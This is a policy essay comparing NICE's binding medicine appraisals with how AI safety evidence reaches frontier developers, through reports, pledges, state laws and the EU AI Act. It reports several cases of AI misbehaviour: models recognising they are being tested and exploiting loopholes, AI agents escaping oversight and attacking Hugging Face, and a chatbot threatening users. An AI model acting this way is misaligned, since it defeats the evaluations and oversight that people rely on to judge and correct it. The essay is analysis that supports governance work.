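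In November 2020 a draft update advised against graded exercise. NICE's reviewers had rated the evidence for it as low or very low quality, and many patients said it had made them worse. NICE planned to publish the final version on 18 August 2021 but postponed it the day before. Several medical royal colleges, which represent doctors, had objected to the changes, and three members of the guideline committee had resigned. NICE said the guideline needed the support of the people who would carry it out.

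Patient groups protested at the delay. NICE brought the two sides together in October and published the guideline on the 29th, still advising against graded exercise. In a medical journal paper, *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence in the NICE guideline for chronic fatigue syndrome and myalgic encephalomyelitis*, White, Abbey and colleagues (2023) accused NICE of eight errors in handling the evidence. NICE rejected the criticism.

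Drug companies also put pressure on NICE before its recommendations were binding, as Glaxo Wellcome did over Relenza in 1999. Even non-binding advice can reduce a company's sales, clinicians' confidence in a treatment and patients' access to it.

In the US agreement, governments bargained over how much the NHS would pay for health, and the mandate made a higher threshold worth bargaining for. In the ME/CFS dispute, however, doctors and patients disagreed about what the trials showed and whether the treatment was safe. The royal colleges were able to delay the guideline because NICE could not make clinicians follow it and so needed their support.

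## How does AI safety evidence reach developers, and what obliges them to act on it?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, learn about safety from their own tests, published research and government evaluators. Very little obliges them to adopt a particular safety practice once evidence supports it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mainly require developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks and follow it. The European Union goes further and can order changes to an individual model. But no public body reviews the evidence on a safety practice and issues a finding that every developer must act on.

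### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to an official evidence synthesis on AI. Governments asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has final responsibility for it. More than 30 people write it, with guidance from over 100 experts.

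Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The companies that reviewed the second edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the main developers saw the evidence before the public did. The writers had full discretion over how to use the comments.

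The second edition covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. It concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable models and leaves out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition covered. It groups the risks into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of human control; and wider effects on jobs and human autonomy. The chapters on managing risk cover companies' practices, technical safeguards, society's resilience and models that anyone can download.

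Bengio and colleagues report that testing a model before release has become less reliable, because models now more often recognise that they are in a test or exploit loopholes in it. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed. Developers that rely on such tests have a good reason to change their methods, but Bengio and colleagues cannot tell them to do so in the report, which by its terms "does not make specific policy recommendations". The panel of government nominees gives only technical feedback.

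Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. They leave governments to decide how to resolve it.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly in this field. The February edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By December 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

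The United Nations has since set up its own group of scientists, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose first publication is its *Preliminary Report*. The General Assembly asked for policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive" assessments, so the panel works under much the same limit.

### The White House pledges and how companies scored

Developers have also made promises directly to governments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that seven companies made pledges in July 2023 and eight more joined in September. Apple followed in July 2024.

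Companies made eight pledges. They promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study the risks to society, and use AI to address major social problems. The White House set no penalty for breaking the pledges and no system for checking whether companies kept them.

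*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed all 16 companies against 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded from the pledges. The researchers looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

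OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The table gives some of the averages:

| What the researchers scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| All pledges, all 16 companies | 53% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group | 74% |
| The ten other companies | 41% |
| Companies that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| Companies that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| Pledge to label AI-generated content | 92% |
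| Pledge to reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Pledge to protect model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on the pledge to protect model weights. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, but the company scores it describes are consistent with 17%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight pledges was a promise to report publicly, and a company might guard its weights well but keep the details secret for security reasons. Other scores are too high. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they met the pledge on labelling such content without doing anything. The rest averaged 84%.

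Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The pledge only mentioned "protecting children" and did not define success.

Every company published its models' capabilities, which also advertises them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information about risks with the government. Companies seem to have kept their promises more often when doing so suited their business. The study cannot show that the pledges changed anything, because it has no figures for what the companies were doing before they signed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers scored better because their practices were already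 closer to the pledges.

Wang and colleagues summarise an earlier check by *MIT Technology Review*, which reached similar conclusions. The magazine asked the seven original signers what they had done in the first year, and six replied. It found more progress on red-teaming and labelling than on sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws.

### A practice that spread and a promise that lapsed

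In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each company sets its own limits, and promised not to develop or release a model if it could not stay below them.

Developers began publishing these frameworks without being legally required to. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the Seoul summit. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Lawmakers then made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers, so the law followed existing practice in part of the industry.

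The contents of a framework are less durable. In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. According to *Time* magazine, the company dropped that promise when it rewrote the framework in February 2026. It argued that pausing would not help anyone if its competitors carried on. The new version still provides for delays, but under narrower conditions. A voluntary promise is hardest to keep when keeping it would put the company behind its rivals, as pausing training would.

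### The promises of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

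The second set, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came out of a meeting that President Macron of France hosted on 9 November (full text in Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting a model down, including during training. They also agree to support testing by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Under that wording, a developer could decide that outside testing of a particular model is not appropriate.

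The signers also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. What this requires of them depends on the standards, and few countries have any for frontier models.

In one of the promises, the signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, but the text sets no deadline for either. This could make evidence synthesis easier, because reviewers could compare one developer's tests with another's, which is difficult when each company designs and describes its own.

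The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signers of the Paris Call, including the UK, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The counts may differ partly because of timing, since Canada said the list was still open and would keep changing, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

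### Government tests before release

Developers can hardly avoid evidence about their own models when a government produces it. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their new models before release. Officials had renegotiated arrangements from the Biden administration (The Star, *US to assess new AI models before their release*, 2026). In June, Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August. They finished on time (Semafor, *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*), but the White House decided not to publish the framework (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, 2026).

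*New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes two cases in which developers changed their plans in response to government concerns. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before its public release on 9 July because the government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it feared that people could use them for cyberattacks.

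A government can therefore influence a release even when its review process is voluntary, because a developer that refuses a request has to consider the government's other powers and its own chances of winning government contracts. But these assessments examined whether particular models were dangerous and did not compare how well different safety practices work. Because the review framework is secret, outside researchers cannot check the methods, and smaller developers that the White House did not brief cannot copy them.

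### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have turned part of the voluntary system into law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of their laws by the think tank AEI, describes all three as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

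SB 53 specifies which subjects the framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer. For example, the developer must explain how it protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators, but the law does not set a level of security or require any particular test. The developer must also describe how it takes account of national and international standards and accepted good practice in the industry. New evidence could influence developers through this requirement if a standards body acts on the evidence first.

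SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could drop a promise to pause as long as it did so openly.

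New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The legislature originally passed a tougher bill that would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban, leaving requirements on what developers disclose, and brought the law much closer to California's.

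Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers must undergo these audits whatever their own frameworks contain.

How much the audits achieve will depend on the standard auditors apply. If they check only whether a developer kept its promises, a company that promised to test each model for a week before release and did so would pass, but so would one that promised a day and tested for a day. To judge whether a week is enough, auditors would need a standard other than the developer's own promise.

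California has the most experience so far, but only since the start of 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state implements SB 53 will affect how other governments regulate frontier AI.

### The European Union's code and the powers behind it

The EU's AI Act places stronger duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act doesn't specify which tests or safeguards to use.

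The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't must show this another way. Most of the leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

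Under that chapter, a developer writes its own framework, as in California, but has less freedom over the contents. It must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Its evaluations must be at least "state of the art". It must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe or that it could not find anyone qualified. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, but must justify the decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

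The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If its evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

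The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission then decides whether to investigate. The alert does not bind the developer, but it can lead to a binding order.

### Amodei's proposal and the objection to it

The United States has no comparable federal law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a co-sponsor. The bill would set national requirements for risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte,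 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government instead of by AI companies. They cited incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped human oversight. In one, agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The groups also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

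Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out his own plan on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation based on five principles:

- developers must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders must test the models and audit the companies
- independent evaluators must work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's
- speed limits must prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself
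- the government must be able to control the pace of frontier development.

Under this plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These specific safety practices would apply whatever a company's own framework said. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has already voluntarily started working with embedded evaluators.

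The plan goes further than a draft bill that Anthropic had reportedly shown lawmakers in October. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), that draft allowed the government to act against a model only if it posed an imminent and catastrophic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Expensive audits could protect the leading companies because smaller rivals would find them harder to afford, and compulsory waits could protect them by making it harder for companies that are behind to catch up.

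Amodei's interest in the outcome is a good reason to examine the details of the rules, such as whether small developers would be exempt, but it does not show that the rules would fail to reduce risk. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Their support could reflect fear of the technology, an interest in keeping new competitors out, or both.

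### Who could issue a binding finding?

The table compares existing arrangements, from least to most binding. It omits Amodei's plan and the FRONTIER Act because they are only proposals.

| Instrument | Does it bind developers? | Particular practices it calls for | Who decides how much risk is acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | No | None | Nobody |
| White House pledges, 2023 | No | Red-teaming, protection of weights and others, loosely worded | The developer |
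| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | Publishing a safety framework | The developer |
| Paris Call, 2026 | No | Shutdown mechanisms; outside testing "where appropriate" | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers; otherwise the developer's own framework | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Incident reports; otherwise the developer's own framework | The developer |
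| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Independent audits from 2028; otherwise mainly the developer's own framework | The developer |
| EU AI Act and code | The Act does; signing the code is voluntary | Evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The developer, but the Commission can intervene |

Suppose strong new research shows that a common safety test misses dangerous behaviour because models detect that they are being tested. The International AI Safety Report could describe the research but not advise developers to abandon the test. In California, a developer that had promised to use the test would comply with its framework by continuing to use it. An auditor in Illinois might confirm that the developer ran the test as promised.

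The European Commission could tell a developer that the test was no longer state of the art and require better evidence about a particular model. But it would be supervising one company at a time, and it has no duty to review the research on each safety practice and publish a conclusion. No organisation judges the evidence on AI safety practices and makes recommendations that others have a legal duty to carry out, as NICE's appraisal committees do for medicines.

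## Would AI safety synthesis need authority like NICE's?

If a respected body merely recommended a cheap safety practice that developers already supported, most of them would probably adopt it. They would be less likely to adopt an expensive one, such as a long independent test before each release, without a legal duty to do so. This is an inference from the NHS's experience, since nobody seems to have compared binding and advisory findings on AI safety. NICE's authority would also be hard to copy, because the funding mandate binds the NHS as a buyer of drugs, and no single customer matters as much to an AI developer as the NHS does to drug companies.

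### Whom NICE binds

Regulation 7 places no obligation on drug companies, which can refuse to submit evidence, keep their prices high or sell their drugs elsewhere. Most cooperate because the NHS is by far the largest buyer of medicines in England and must pay for whatever NICE recommends. To win those sales, they build economic models, disclose their trial data and offer discounts.

A binding finding on AI safety would add to developers' costs without guaranteeing any sales, so they would have reasons to withhold evidence, dispute the finding and do as little as the rule allowed. They would cooperate as drug companies do only if someone they depended on rewarded them for adopting the recommended practice.

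People who compare AI with medicines usually have licensing in mind, not NICE. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, asked developers to open their models to independent testers before release, according to Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared this with the safety assessment of aircraft and drugs. The MHRA assesses the safety of drugs in the UK. Smakman and Davies (2024), in *New rules?*, also look for lessons about AI in medicines licensing, finance and climate policy.

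There seems to be no published proposal for an AI body with powers like those behind NICE's appraisals. The closest is *Do we need a ‘What Works Centre’ for public sector AI?* (Parker, 2025). What Works Centres review evidence for British public services, and NICE is the oldest of them. Imogen Parker, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes a centre that would compare AI tools with other ways of doing the same job, such as assessing benefit claims, and help officials choose. It would not examine how developers make their models safe, and Parker does not suggest that anyone should have to follow its advice.

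*Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation* sets out NICE's plans for AI, but they concern using AI in its own work and evaluating AI products for the NHS.

### Who could play the NHS's part?

Governments, insurers and cloud providers all have something that developers want. Whether they could insist on a safety practice depends on a simple comparison. A developer that cares only about profit will comply if:

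Profit lost by refusing > cost of the practice + profit lost through delay

Suppose independent testing costs £2 million and delays a model by four weeks, and each week's delay costs the developer £10 million in profit. Complying would then cost £42 million. A customer worth £5 million in profit could not make the developer wait, but a group of customers worth £50 million could. A drug company that refuses to deal with NICE risks losing most of its English sales, so cooperating is nearly always more profitable.

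Governments buy a lot of AI, but each is one customer among many. The United States has the most influence, and both OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to models in 2026 after US officials raised concerns. The UK is in a weaker position. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests, warning that if the UK acted alone it could lose access to technology developed overseas. Business Quarter notes that British organisations mostly rent AI through subscriptions and cloud services. A developer could likewise decline a government contract that set strict conditions.

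Drug companies make similar threats, as Glaxo Wellcome did over Relenza, and ministers did not give in then. The British government also wants more power over developers than Reynolds's remarks suggest. In October 2026 it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Still, a power to test a model that worries officials is much narrower than a rule that every developer must allow tests.

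Developers would find it harder to refuse several governments acting together. The UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use the position to agree a "Manchester Compact" covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. If members also bought only from developers that met those standards, a developer that refused would lose many government customers at once.

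An insurer could charge more for liability cover, or refuse it, if a developer skipped outside testing. This would matter only to a developer that expected to pay for harm its models caused. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists liability and redress among the gaps in the UK's rules. Insurers also set prices from past losses, and there would be none for the kind of catastrophe that worries governments. Such a catastrophe could also cost more than any insurer could pay.

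Cloud providers rent out the computing power that many developers need, so they could enforce a condition within hours. But Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop models, so they would be judging their rivals. Providers also have little reason to turn away a large customer unless the law requires it.

A licensing regulator would have the most leverage, because a developer could not legally sell a model without the regulator's approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that American senators were negotiating a bill in September 2026 that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Most of the leading Western developers are American, so they would find an American regulator much harder to avoid than a British one.

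### Putting outside testing through an appraisal

Testing by outsiders before release is a good trial case because it has wide support and real costs. The steps below are NICE's, but no source applies them to AI in this way.

NICE starts by defining the question, and for a drug it can specify the dose and the patients. "Outside testing" of an AI system could mean many things, depending on who the testers are and what they can access. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes between tests run by the developer's staff, by contractors and by people independent of the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "black-box" access, in which testers can only send a model requests and read its replies, and "white-box" access to its internal workings. Testers may also need the training data, internal documents or a version of the model that does not refuse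 dangerous requests.

The length of testers' access to a model is the closest equivalent to a drug's dose. Developers rarely give outsiders access more than a few weeks before launch. In a short period, testers can find obvious weaknesses using basic methods. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that with more time, testers can design tests for the particular model and fix faults in those tests, which makes hidden capabilities more likely to be found. Longer access may also delay the release. A workable question would be whether developers of the most capable models should give independent testers six weeks of white-box access before release.

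The comparator in an appraisal is current care, and the equivalent here would be the testing that developers already do or allow. *FLARE-AI* argues that independent testers bring wider expertise and have fewer conflicts of interest. It also treats testing after release as essential, so a committee should consider that as a second comparator. Testing after release does not delay the release, but a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The committee could define both comparators fairly easily, but it would find it harder to learn what current testing achieves, because developers choose how much to publish.

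### No equivalent of the QALY

The appraisal fails at the outcome measure because AI safety has no common unit like the QALY. Counting the flaws that testers find would give a rude answer the same weight as instructions for a biological weapon. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that tests often fail to measure what their designers intended and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most.

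A committee could try to estimate deaths prevented. Suppose that a model could cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people, that six weeks of outside testing halves the chance of it, and that complying costs the developer £62 million, made up of £2 million for the tests and £10 million for each week of delay. The result depends almost entirely on how likely the disaster was to begin with:

| Chance of disaster without outside testing | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
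|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | £12.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | £124 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | £1.24 billion |

The costs in the table differ a hundredfold, whereas even the disputed estimates of what the NHS pays for a QALY differ less than fourfold. Nobody has data that would show which row is right, and the assumption that testing halves the risk is just as arbitrary.

Without a common outcome, a committee also cannot set a cost-effectiveness threshold. It could instead limit risk, such as by allowing no more than a certain chance of a given disaster, but it would need the same missing probability to know whether a model met the limit. The MPs' committee puts defining the harms and acceptable risks first on its list of gaps. Someone would also have to choose the limit, and developers currently mostly choose their own, whereas ministers now set the threshold for medicines.

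### What the evidence would look like

The best evidence for outside testing comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced models. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let people use the model to develop biological weapons. No law required OpenAI to fix them, but it fixed them all before the release.

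This shows that outsiders can find serious flaws and that a developer will sometimes act on them. An appraisal committee would ask how many of those flaws OpenAI's own staff would have found in the same time, and whether anyone would have exploited the rest. The GPT-5 case has no comparison group, so the committee couldn't answer either question from it.

Most of the other evidence is opinion. Researchers at MIT found that testing and auditing were the measures most often mentioned in 13 documents on reducing AI risk, with 127 mentions. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts to judge 27 measures, because little research had established how well such measures work. Expert support is useful when deciding what to study, but NICE would not recommend a drug based on how often doctors mentioned it.

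A developer could run a better study by planting known flaws in a model and asking two teams to look for them. Suppose it plants 20. Its own staff find 12, and independent testers find 5 that the staff missed. Outside testing would raise the detection rate from 60% to 85%:

Detection rate = (12 + 5) ÷ 20 = 85%

Adding a second in-house team would show whether independence makes a difference or only the extra hours do. The study would measure detection rather than harm, and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Even so, several developers could repeat it, and reviewers could then combine the results.

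Reviewers would also need developers to hand over the results of both failed and successful tests. NICE can ask a company to sign a statement that it has disclosed its trial data, because the company wants a recommendation. The MPs' committee says the UK has no statutory powers to obtain access to models. AISI's budget is also limited. By Metreweli's figures, its £80 million a year is about 0.004% of global spending on AI, which is more than £2 trillion.

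### Duty, appeal and speed

A duty to allow outside testing would be easy to write but could achieve little. An ICB can comply with the funding mandate even if no doctor prescribes the drug. Similarly, a developer could give testers their six weeks, read their report and release the model unchanged. The duty would also have to cover what happens when testers find something serious.

Appeals would create a problem that NICE does not have. A developer that disputed a test result could reasonably ask to see the test, just as the maker of the Alzheimer's drug won a working copy of NICE's economic model. But the developer could then train its next AI model to pass that test without making the model safer. An appeal panel could examine the test in private, although the developer would have to trust a process it could not fully check.

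NICE's timetable is also too slow for judging individual models. The periods for evidence, questions, drafting and appeals, plus the three months before commissioners must pay, add up to about 240 days, not counting the academic critique or the wait for a committee meeting. By then the developer may have replaced the model.

A committee could avoid most of this delay by appraising outside testing once, as a practice, instead of appraising every model. The testers could then choose tests to suit each release. But a practice can also become less effective, as ordinary safety tests have now that more models recognise when they are being tested. A finding about outside testing would therefore need an expiry date. A provisional duty to allow outside testing could work like NICE's managed access, and whether the duty continued would depend on the testers' results.

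### Would developers skip costly practices?

The case for a binding duty is that, without one, organisations often don't follow recommendations that are expensive or put them at a disadvantage. In the NHS, very few ICBs follow NICE's advice on IVF. AI companies scored poorly on their pledge to protect model weights, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training when competition made keeping it a disadvantage. *New rules?* concludes from medicines, finance and climate policy that voluntary schemes are no substitute for a regulator with enforcement powers.

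Competition makes this argument stronger for AI than for the NHS. A developer that waits six weeks for test results may lose customers to a rival that does not wait, whereas an ICB that pays for three cycles of IVF does not lose patients to an ICB that pays for one. If the law made both developers wait, neither would lose customers to the other by waiting. Safety staff inside a company could also use that legal duty to resist pressure for an early launch, much as NHS staff used NICE's advice on taxanes to get money for the drugs.

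Developers already allow outside testing without a legal duty, as AISI's work on GPT-5 shows, but they decide how much to allow. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge the safeguards there. Governments can also interfere with voluntary access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed its position. A British law would not have solved that problem, because the companies would have had to choose between the two governments.

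Massachusetts may become the first American state to require the tests themselves. Its Senate has passed a provision for independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill has no such provision, and the bill lapses if the two chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

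### Could publicity, lawsuits and customers be enough?

Some of NICE's most successful recommendations, such as those on Relenza and dental antibiotics, carried no duty to fund, although following them also saved money. Large AI developers have reputations to protect, and the banks and hospitals that buy their models do not want unsafe ones. A developer that refused outside tests might have to explain its refusal to every major customer.

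Lawsuits could add to the pressure. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, suggest giving courts the power to compare a developer's safety records with those of its peers. If most developers allowed six weeks of outside testing, one that allowed three days would struggle to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care. Good practice could spread this way without a government body specifying it.

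However, the plan depends on developers keeping written records that an opponent could use against them in court. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to companies about avoiding such records, and therefore want the law to require documentation. So even a system that relies on lawsuits needs some compulsion, though only to make developers produce information.

Customers and courts also deal badly with the gravest risks. People who have never used a model could die in an attack planned with its help, and their interests do not affect its sales. A court can order compensation only after the harm, and only up to what the company can pay. Publicity and lawsuits work better for frequent, visible harms, such as bad advice or leaked data, for which customers can compare developers' records.

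### What if the practice does not work?

A mandate could also force developers to follow bad advice. NICE amended its advice on paclitaxel for ovarian cancer, and its advice against preventive antibiotics before dental work may have contributed to a rise in heart infections. AI safety has weaker evidence than medicine and changes faster, so a binding recommendation would be more likely to be wrong than one from NICE.

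If the law required a fixed set of tests, developers would learn to pass them and might stop paying for better methods that the law did not recognise. Officials might not notice. *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Horton, 2026) reports that the British government still lacks ways to measure whether oversight of AI in public services works, and the most dangerous models are harder to oversee than the AI used in those services.

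This is a strong objection to specifying particular tests in law. It has less force against a duty to give testers access, because testers could change their methods whenever they liked. It also doesn't justify leaving matters as they are, because developers already rely on tests of uncertain value, and voluntary practices can become entrenched too.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

AI policy researchers disagree about what to do while the evidence is weak. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) divides the work into producing evidence, combining it and reaching agreement among experts. It argues that researchers produce plenty of evidence and the International AI Safety Report combines it, but there is no process for reaching agreement. Public health has GRADE, a system for rating how far to trust a body of evidence, but AI policy has no settled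 equivalent.

Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to fill the gap. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who reach conclusions by discussion instead of voting. When they can't agree, they state how uncertain they are and record the dissent. The IPCC has produced six main reports in 37 years, so an AI version would have to work much faster. The AI version's findings, like NICE's guidelines, would influence decisions without binding anyone.

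Casper and colleagues worry more about the risks of waiting. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by asking for more proof. Much of the evidence on AI also comes from companies with an interest in the result. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. If governments act only on existing evidence, companies can avoid regulation by not producing any.

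Casper and colleagues single out an earlier article in which Bommasani and 16 others said that "highly committal" policies should rest on strong evidence about the risks. Five of the 17, including a vice president at Meta, had business interests that the article did not disclose. Casper and colleagues also use NeurIPS as an example of industry influence, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at its 2023 conference. Bommasani accepts that the conference depends heavily on industry money, but thinks rules on conflicts of interest could manage the problem.

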